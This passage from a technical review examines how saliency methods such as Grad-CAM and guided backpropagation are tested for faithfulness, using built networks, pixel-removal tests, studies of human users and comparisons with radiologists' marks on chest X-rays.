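Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that designing the images is not enough to know the right answer, because a trained network may solve the task in an unintended way. They trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left corner, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another near the bottom right. The network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the shapes near the corners, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central shapes. A correct map would therefore highlight only the shapes near the corners, and a test that counted both shapes as the correct explanation would mark it wrong.

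Two training images are an extreme case, and the objection is weaker against CLEVR-XAI, because a network can find out the colour of a sphere only by looking at the sphere. When Arras and colleagues kept only the questions about colour, the results barely changed, with guided backpropagation at 0.64 and Grad-CAM still at 0.09. For questions about shape, though, the network could use the object's shadow, which is outside the outlines.

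Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the weights themselves. One of their networks counts the white pixels in an image and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. Every white pixel matters equally, and black pixels have no effect. Another counts the pixels of several colours and picks the most common colour. Pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, pixels of the other colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

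The methods were ranked by F1 score, which combines the share of a map's brightness that falls on the right pixels with the share of the right pixels that the map highlights.

| | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Entries ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pixels | 5th | 7th | 11 |
| Colours, only pixels for the answer | 3rd | 8th | 8 |
| Colours, pixels for and against | 6th | 5th | 8 |

The network used for the last row also lacked the part that imitates unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar colours, so the change in rank has more than one possible cause. In the white-pixel test, guided backpropagation found most of the white pixels but also highlighted black pixels among them.

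Grad-CAM's low ranks come partly from enlarging a coarse map. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct map to match Grad-CAM's coarseness and considered only the pixels for the answer, Grad-CAM passed their threshold of 0.5. Testing on this network also can't reveal the averaging error, because a red pixel counts the same wherever it is, so a single weight for the red feature map is correct.

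Guided backpropagation came third for a similarly specific reason. The network keeps a separate channel for each colour almost all the way to the output. A signal that starts at the probability of "red" is positive for the red channel and negative for the others. The backward ReLU removes the negative values, and the remaining signal leads to the red pixels. A trained classifier doesn't have separate channels for each class, because classes like "boxer" and "tiger cat" share most of their features.

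### From built networks to ordinary ones

For Zhang and colleagues, failing on one network shows that a method isn't always faithful on networks of that type, but a method that passes may still fail on another. A failure also doesn't show how often the same error occurs in practice. An ordinary VGG-16 has unequal weights across the image, which is enough for averaging to cause errors, but training would not normally make nine rows of them exactly zero.

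DiFull even creates the error in ResNet-18, which normally avoids it by using global average pooling. Rao and colleagues replaced that pooling with separate pooling for each quarter of the grid. The derivative is then zero in three quarters, and Grad-CAM spreads the remaining quarter's value over all four. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull may be an artificial setting not found in typical networks. A milder version, which leaves some overlap between neighbouring pictures, gave very similar results, but it also pools each quarter separately.

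Setting weights by hand can introduce oddities. To detect a colour value of 5, the network of Zhang and colleagues computes a function that rises from 0 at 4 to 1 at 5 and falls back to 0 at 6. The function has a sharp corner at 5, so it has no derivative there. Software usually treats a ReLU with an input of zero as off, which here gives a slope of 1. The detector's plain gradient at its target colour therefore depends on that convention. Inputs in trained networks almost never land exactly on such a corner.

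As Rao and colleagues note, the blind zone and DiFull can also identify impossible attributions but can't be used to judge how a map divides its brightness within the region connected to the score. The main objection to guided backpropagation concerns attributions within that region. Testing it would require a trained network with shared features and an image in which two classes are known to depend on different regions. DiFull guarantees that the classes depend on different regions, but it gives each region its own head. The ordinary grids use a shared head without that guarantee.

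## Does removing the highlighted pixels show that a map is faithful?

Researchers can prove that a method makes a certain error by building a special network, but most people want to know whether they can trust a map from an ordinary one. The usual test is to hide the places that the map highlights and run the network again. If the class score falls, it apparently depended on those places. This test has been the main empirical defence of Grad-CAM since the original paper.

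### The original test

Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of an image at a time and recorded how much the score changed. They used the resulting occlusion map as their reference and computed its rank correlation with each heat map. These are the averages over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007:

| | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
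| c-MWP (a form of excitation backpropagation) | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network than all existing methods. But every correlation in the table is weak. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.254 means that Grad-CAM and the occlusion map agree about 59% of the time on which of two random places matters more. Guided backpropagation agrees with the occlusion map about 56% of the time, and a coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

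The low correlations could also be partly due to the reference, occlusion. CAM's values add up exactly to its network's score, yet its correlation with occlusion was lower than Grad-CAM's. However, CAM needs a pooling head, so its figure must come from a different network. Like the gradient, occlusion misses redundant evidence, such as a dog's two ears when either one would be enough.

### Deletion, insertion and average drop

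*RISE* (2018) introduced two scores, deletion and insertion, which are computed by removing or restoring many pixels in sequence. For deletion, the tester removes pixels from brightest to dimmest on the heat map and plots the class probability after each step. A good map should make the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

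Suppose an image has four patches, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. One map ranks the patches sensibly, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Sky, grass, body, head | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

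The bottom row, read from right to left, is also the sensible map's insertion curve. Its first two values are 0.05 for the blank image and 0.60 with only the head. The map's insertion score is therefore 0.71.

Deletion measures how much the probability of a class falls when the pixels a map highlights are removed, and insertion measures how much it rises when only those pixels are shown. The two tests can favour different maps. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.4 if the nose is visible, plus 0.6 if at least one ear is. One map highlights only the nose and another only the left ear. In a photo that shows the nose and both ears, removing the nose lowers the probability from 1 to 0.6, while removing the left ear leaves it at 1, so deletion favours the nose map. Insertion favours the ear map, because the left ear alone gives 0.6 and the nose alone gives 0.4.

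| | Highlighted part removed | Only the highlighted part kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Left ear | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The nose map scores better when the highlighted pixels are removed, but the ear map does better when only those pixels are kept. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that the two kinds of measure can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't settle which measure to use, so anyone who uses one has to justify it by what the explanation claims. For instance, the claim that the network could not have decided without a region should be tested by removing that region.

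Average drop is a simpler measure. The tester multiplies the image by the heat map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and records the percentage by which the class probability falls. A smaller drop counts as better. This favours broad maps, because a map that is bright almost everywhere barely changes the image and gets a drop near zero. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out average drop and a companion measure, the share of images in which the probability rises, because other researchers had found a flaw in both. They reported deletion and insertion instead, but called these imperfect too, since they give the network images unlike any in its training data.

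### What to put in the hole

Unfamiliar images can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. A deletion curve may likewise be steep only because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels.

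The ranking of methods also depends on the fill-in value. Suppose a network's score is $x_1 + 3x_2$, and an image has $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. Painting the first pixel black (0) lowers the score by 0.9, and painting the second black lowers it by 0.6, so the first seems more important. Painting the first pixel mid-grey (0.5) lowers the score by 0.4, but painting the second mid-grey raises it by 0.9.

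Picard, Boissin and colleagues prove in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) that this problem affects linear networks in general. With black as the fill-in, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score. With random noise added to the pixels, the expected change depends only on the weights, and they name the plain gradient and SmoothGrad as best. Taken literally, their noise lies between 0 and 1 and so brightens pixels on average, so the score falls fastest if the pixels with the most negative weights get the noise first. This reverses the gradient's order, but the best order still depends on the fill-in.

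They also tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fill-ins, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the fill-in. Their ranking by insertion score was much more stable, but about 80% of that score came from images far from anything in the training data, so a map scores well mostly by quickly making a strange image look normal to the network. An image made entirely of fill-in should give no reason to prefer any class, yet with most of the fill-ins the network predicted one with high confidence.

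Among the standard fill-ins, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. A program that paints in realistic content doesn't solve this. If a network recognises huskies by the surrounding snow, the program replaces that snow with more snow, so the evidence remains. Picard and colleagues propose computing an image that brings the activations just before the final layer close to zero. Using this image as the fill-in gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping the result from looking strange, but a new one must be computed for each network.

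### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate lost information from unfamiliar images. The steps are as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the brightest pixels, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Lower accuracy means that the map found more of the useful pixels.

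One test compared results with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. It removed inputs in the order given by a ranking that put those four last. When the model was not retrained, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative inputs had been removed.

They then applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. Guided backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did about as badly, though all three methods had seemed to work when the networks weren't retrained.

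Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, but others did, using the small CIFAR-10 images. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the retrained network lost no accuracy when up to 70% of the pixels were removed in the order guided backpropagation ranked them, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found Grad-CAM among the best.

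Hooker and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that produced the maps. If the original network relied on a dog's ears and ignored its tail, the retrained one can learn to use the tail once the ears are removed. Accuracy then barely falls, even though the map correctly highlighted the ears. ROAR is therefore a better test of which pixels carry information in the data than of which ones a particular network used.

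### The shape of the hole

The retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shape of the removed region alone held almost as much information about the class as the whole damaged image. This probably contributes to guided backpropagation's poor result, because the brightest pixels in its maps lie along the edges of the object, and replacing them with a flat colour traces the outline. The 2022 paper also introduced ROAD (remove and debias), a successor to ROAR meant to stop the network from learning from the shape of the removed region.

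Holes of the same size can also remove very different amounts of information. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when they removed random single pixels, but only 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a bird's missing head. Neither way of removing pixels used any knowledge of a network, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

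Song and colleagues then blurred heat maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The smoothness of the removed regions accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. The results of blurring Grad-CAM maps were inconclusive, probably because those maps are already smooth.

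This makes Grad-CAM's good results on CIFAR-10 weaker evidence that its maps are faithful. "Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation" had already suggested that smoothness might explain those results, and found that its own maps did as well as Grad-CAM's once they were smoothed. The results don't show that Grad-CAM highlights the wrong places, but a fair comparison would need equally smooth maps made without using the network, such as random blobs.

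Deletion without retraining has a different bias. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) notes that it gives better scores to maps concentrated on the few pixels to which the network is most sensitive. On 200 bird photographs, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score of nine methods but only the sixth-best insertion score. Most of the other methods come with their own networks, so the scores depend on the networks as well as the maps.

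Some researchers now train a program to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. *Learn to Rank* (2026) replaces the sorting of pixels with a smooth approximation, so that training can improve these scores directly. This is reasonable if the user wants good scores, but they are then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness, because the program may have learned which holes in the image disrupt the network's output most.

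### How a map can ignore the class and still pass

Guided backpropagation can do well on removal tests that don't retrain the network, as Binder and colleagues found when they blurred the highlighted regions. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how the method adds up the weights of active neurons. A pixel with a high value in the map feeds many active neurons, so removing it disturbs much of what the network computes, including the class score.

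The score can fall for this reason even if the map doesn't depend on the class. Most test photographs show one main object, and the tester usually measures the probability of the class that the network chose, which is normally that object. Removing the pixels highlighted by any map that locates the object will therefore lower the probability. Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for the most and least likely classes. For the photograph of the corgi, using the map for "black widow spider" would remove nearly the same pixels in nearly the same order as using the map for "corgi", so the spider map would pass the test as an explanation of "corgi".

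Any photograph that contains two classes the network knows, such as a boxer and a tiger cat, allows a better test. Removing pixels in the order of the "tiger cat" map should lower the "tiger cat" score much faster than the "boxer" score. If both scores fall together, the map shows what the network relies on in general but doesn't explain why one class scored higher than the other.

### A breast MRI study

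*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examined how much the results of removal tests depend on such choices in medical imaging. Poolpol and colleagues trained a network to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and tested the maps on 116 scans. The network was a vision transformer, which divides each image into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others. It can therefore leave a patch out of its calculations, a method the paper calls attention masking. An ordinary convolutional network can't do this, because its filters need a number at every pixel.

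They compared attention masking with three ways of filling in the removed pixels: extreme black, extreme white and the lowest brightness in the scan. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is a method for transformers that combines gradients with the links between patches.

| | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
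| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. The black was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, so a few such patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, all three methods did clearly better than the random order.

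In Poolpol and colleagues' experiments, what replaced the removed patches determined whether the test could distinguish the methods from chance. But Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods with every replacement, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed.

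The study also tested maps that are the same for every class. One of them, which shows only how strongly the network's last layer draws on each patch, had a deletion score of 0.407, slightly better than HiResCAM's 0.417. So a map can score well without depending on the class. Class information seemed to help Grad-CAM, whose score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 when its maps were averaged over the three classes. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so the averaging may not account for the whole difference.

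Grad-CAM's results are good evidence that its bright patches mattered to this network. They are weaker evidence about convolutional networks, for which attention masking isn't available. The network was also right on only 57% of the scans. HiResCAM's lower rank doesn't contradict its proof of correctness, because the proof doesn't cover this network.

### Two applied defences of Grad-CAM

Applied papers increasingly use these measures to support their heat maps. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs, with 96.37% accuracy. They wanted to know whether it relied on the hand or the classroom behind it. In 200 test images, they removed pixels by blurring them, and compared the order given by Grad-CAM with a random order and with the order given by Grad-CAM++,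 a variant whose maps were more compact on this network.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | not given |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |

Grad-CAM clearly scored better than the random order on both curves, which supports the claim that the network relied on the area around the hand. Ahmed and Syfullah also argue that the broader Grad-CAM maps are more faithful because the network uses the whole hand. The average drop is poor evidence for this because it favours broad maps, but the deletion and insertion scores also support it.

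The test doesn't show which part of the hand distinguishes one sign from another. In five misclassified images that were examined, the maps for the correct sign and for the network's answer both fell on the same hand. A plain outline of the hand might have scored as well as Grad-CAM, but the test didn't include one.

Ahmed and Syfullah also co-wrote *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), a study of plant diseases that used the same measures and got a less favourable result. They trained a similar network to recognise 12 healthy and diseased states of radish, potato and pointed gourd, with 99.52% accuracy. On insertion, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ narrowly beat the random order, scoring 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902. On deletion, both did considerably worse than random, scoring 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225. Grad-CAM had a smaller average drop than Grad-CAM++, at 41.5% against 61.6%.

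Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region. They therefore consider insertion and average drop more informative for these images, and conclude that the highlighted region carries the evidence the network uses. Their explanation of the deletion result is plausible, but if the evidence is spread over the whole leaf, a bright region doesn't show where the decisive evidence was. The insertion result adds little support for their conclusion, because restoring random pixels worked almost as well.

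A test can support a map only if a bad result would have counted against it, but both papers chose between the measures after seeing the results. The sign-language paper treated beating the random order on deletion as confirmation, while the plant paper treated doing worse than that order as a weakness of the measure.

The random order is also a poor control in both studies. It scatters small changes over the whole image, while following a Grad-CAM map changes one connected region. Scattered changes damage a leaf's texture everywhere, which could explain why the random order scored better on deletion. The maps may have scored better on insertion because restoring one connected region brings back a natural-looking piece of leaf. Moving each Grad-CAM map to a random position on the leaf would give a control of the same shape. If the moved maps scored as well as the originals, the location of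 the bright region would not have affected the result.

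## Do the maps help people judge a network?

Removal tests measure how a network responds when pixels are removed, but they don't involve people. Most users want a heat map to help them decide whether to trust a network or one of its answers. A map could make their judgement more accurate, or it could just make them more confident, which would be worse than having no map.

### Naming the class and rating the network

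In their original work on Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues ran studies with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. In one study, 43 workers saw maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and chose which of the two each map depicted. The study covered 90 combinations of photograph and class, and each map received nine answers.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
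| DeconvNet | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| DeconvNet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

A worker who guessed would be right half the time, as would one who saw the same picture for both classes and always named the more prominent object. Guided backpropagation's low score therefore fits the finding that its maps barely depend on the class. Multiplying its maps by the Grad-CAM map raised the score by 16.79 percentage points, though workers were still wrong almost 40% of the time.

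This shows that Grad-CAM adds information about the class, but not that its maps are faithful to the network. An image-segmentation program with no access to the network would have scored close to 100%, and a faithful map would have scored badly if the network recognized sheep by the grass around them.

In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was the more accurate network, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. The workers saw only cases in which both networks were correct, and rated which seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating was 1.00 in VGG-16's favour with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the maps can help people trust the network that generalises better.

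But most of the workers' preference for VGG-16 was already there with guided backpropagation, whose maps show little about the decision. The workers may simply have preferred sharper pictures. AlexNet's first layer uses 11 × 11 pixel filters and VGG-16's uses 3 × 3, and small filters give guided backpropagation a cleaner copy of the image even when the weights are random. With only one pair of networks, the study can't distinguish the effect of sharpness from that of reliability. Repeating it with untrained copies of both networks would have shown how much of the preference didn't depend on training.

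Ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation in a study cited by Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*.

Researchers still use both designs. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries looked at heat maps and said which class the model was focusing on. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether a plain gradient map gave them enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. Asking people to name the class favours maps that find the object, while asking about trust favours maps that increase trust, whether or not that trust is warranted.

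### Giving people a faulty network

A more demanding test is to give people a network with a known fault and see whether they reject it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's answers and heat maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

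| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Some training labels wrong | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Misleading backgrounds in training | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Participants also rejected a network with a random last layer and one that had to classify breeds it had never learned. But in all these cases except the misleading backgrounds, they relied mainly on the network's wrong answers and rarely on the maps.

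The misleading backgrounds are the most relevant case, because a network that relies on the background can still give correct answers. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some recommended the network anyway. Adebayo and colleagues take this to suggest that a map can reveal a fault without leading people to a reliable decision. The lower ratings suggest that the maps made participants doubt the network. However, the study only compared three kinds of map, so it doesn't show how people would have rated the network without one.

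In a separate test without people, the maps did contain the necessary information. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo, and it then classified the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. In the maps from every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, much of the brightness was on the background. But the maps could not have helped even a careful reader find wrong training labels, because the map for a training image looked much the same whether the network had learned the right label for it or the wrong one.

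### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In practice, a developer usually doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 200 people and warned only some of them that the network might rely on a spurious signal (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The study tested SmoothGrad and two methods that don't produce heat maps. TCAV measures how much an answer depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The other method shows the training images that most influenced an answer. The ratings again run from 1 to 5, and the table gives medians.

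| | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only TCAV led people to clearly reject the faulty network, and only when they were given a warning. SmoothGrad lowered the median rating for the faulty network from 4 to 3, so it made people hesitate, but a company might still release the network despite such doubts.

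Neither study showed people Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation maps, but the 2022 study tested guided backpropagation by computation, on networks that estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray. The faulty network had learned to associate a hospital tag with the youngest age group. The table shows how similar the maps are, measured by SSIM.

| | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
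| Faulty network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps, images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation was best at showing the tag when the network relied on it. But it also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, as expected of a method that redraws edges, since a printed tag has many. The gap between the faulty and the sound network is larger for guided backpropagation (0.20) than for the plain gradient (0.09), so it might work well for someone who could compare the two networks. But most users have only one network, and a highlighted tag would look like a fault to them whether or not the network relied on it.

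The bottom row concerns a user who doesn't suspect the tag and looks at ordinary images. Guided backpropagation's maps for the two networks were so similar that this user would be unlikely to notice the fault. The plain gradient's maps differed more, but gradient maps are noisy and can also differ between two networks without the fault. When the spurious signal was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew about it.

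Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a network relies on a visible signal to compute maps for images that contain the signal, and for the class associated with it. But a user with such a suspicion can test it without a map, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm that their own networks were faulty. They added the signal to images from other classes and called a network faulty if its answer changed to the associated class more than 85% of the time. This test gives stronger evidence than any heat map, so the maps are most useful for suggesting what to test.

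There is some evidence that the maps can help people judge a network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on images with a marker in one corner. Its accuracy was 98.0% on images with the marker and 63.0% on images without it. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in that corner for 100% of images with the marker and 92% of images without it. For the plain gradient, the figures were 96% and 56%. For a network trained without the marker, the brightest point was rarely in that corner. A developer who repeatedly saw the map highlight an empty corner would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing about the marker. But a shortcut that always appears in the same corner is about the easiest kind to notice.

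*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the pessimistic conclusion, using a new score to argue that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. A computed score can show that the explanations contain the information needed to detect a shortcut, but the 2020 study suggests that people may not act on it.

### Doctors and misleading predictions

A randomised study led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians judge an AI model. The Hospitalist reported that 226 clinicians in 13 US states saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from deliberately biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points when shown alone and by about nine when shown with explanations.

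The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Even though they revealed the bias, they recovered only about two of the 11 points, so making heat maps more faithful would not by itself solve this problem.

When the model was not biased, clinicians who saw its predictions and explanations did more than four points better than without any AI. The predictions could account for most of that improvement.

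In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Seeing each image for the second time could explain some of both improvements. A bright spot on a tumour also shows the radiologist what the network found. If the network is usually right, following it raises accuracy even if the radiologist learns nothing about when it is wrong.

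*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes a smaller gain. Experts who worked with a model and its concept explanations were right 75% of the time, and those who also had saliency maps were right 81.7%. The sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09). For lay people, the model's accuracy mattered most, and they showed signs of trusting the model too much.

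A map can also stay the same when a network's performance drops. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's performance fell by 8.6% while its heat maps did not change. Experts identified the altered images correctly less than 44.8% of the time, so checking the image and the map would not have reliably revealed the problem.

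### Heat maps against radiologists' marks

Chest X-rays are the best-studied medical case, because researchers can compare the maps with radiologists' marks of where a disease appears. Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on two collections of X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air outside the lung) and one for pneumonia. They treated a map's brightness at each pixel as a prediction of whether that pixel lay in the marked area, and scored these predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

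| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on radiologists' marks | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average of the training marks is the same for every patient, whatever their X-ray shows. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did no better than this average for pneumothorax and did worse for pneumonia. Only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients and highlights whole regions, did better than the average in both collections.

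Arun and colleagues also tested whether maps change when the weights are randomised, and whether separately trained networks give similar maps. No method passed every test. Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test, but Arun and colleagues judged the maps only after randomising every layer, so the result doesn't conflict with its insensitivity to the last layers. The test with separately trained networks is hard to interpret because two networks may rely on different evidence.

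A team including Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren and Pranav Rajpurkar published a larger comparison in 2022, which Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarises. Its benchmark, CheXlocalize, covers ten findings. Two radiologists drew the correct outlines for the test images, and three others marked the same images for a human comparison. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods tested. But averaged across the findings, its overlap with the correct outlines was 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point they chose.

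The gap was largest for small or irregular targets. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the radiologists', probably because radiologists disagree about where the hazy area ends. The radiologists had an advantage because they knew which findings were present in each image, while the network had to detect them.

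Later work suggests that even these scores overstate the maps' accuracy. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around each map's bright region and compared it with a box of the same size in a shifted, random or central position. CAM and Grad-CAM beat the best of these positions on only two to four of seven findings in one collection, and on two of eight in CheXlocalize. The three radiologists beat the best position on four to seven. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed place succeeded every time, since the heart is always in about the same place. A high score for that finding therefore doesn't show that the map responded to the patient's image.

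### Is the network or the map at fault?

A map that misses the disease may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network relied on something else. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the disease. A correct map would then highlight the tube and get a low score, because much of the tube may lie outside the marked area.

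The CheXlocalize team likewise concludes that one can't tell from a low score alone whether the network, the map or both are at fault. The team considers a good network with a bad map the most dangerous case, because a hospital might reject the network for no good reason. Something similar happened with the chest CT network for which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart instead of the lungs.

The error that HiResCAM corrects, which comes from Grad-CAM's averaging, can't explain why the maps for the chest X-ray networks miss the disease. The CheXlocalize team got its best results with DenseNet-121, and that network's pooling head prevents the averaging from causing this error. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) checked this on eight X-rays in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* and found that Grad-CAM and CAM agreed almost exactly.

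The remaining possible causes are the coarse grid, the wide area of the image that affects each cell, and the network itself. The grid probably explains much of the failure on small lesions, but Chapagai and colleagues' results suggest that the network also contributes. On the CheXlocalize images, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's maps fell inside the correct outline for 54.1% of all marked findings, but for 68.7% of those the network had detected. Even a perfect map can't show where a network saw a disease that it missed. Chapagai and colleagues had trained the network at a different hospital, which may have made such misses more common.

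### Can a map warn that an answer is wrong?

A hospital that installs a classifier needs to know which of its answers are wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps help identify them. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false.

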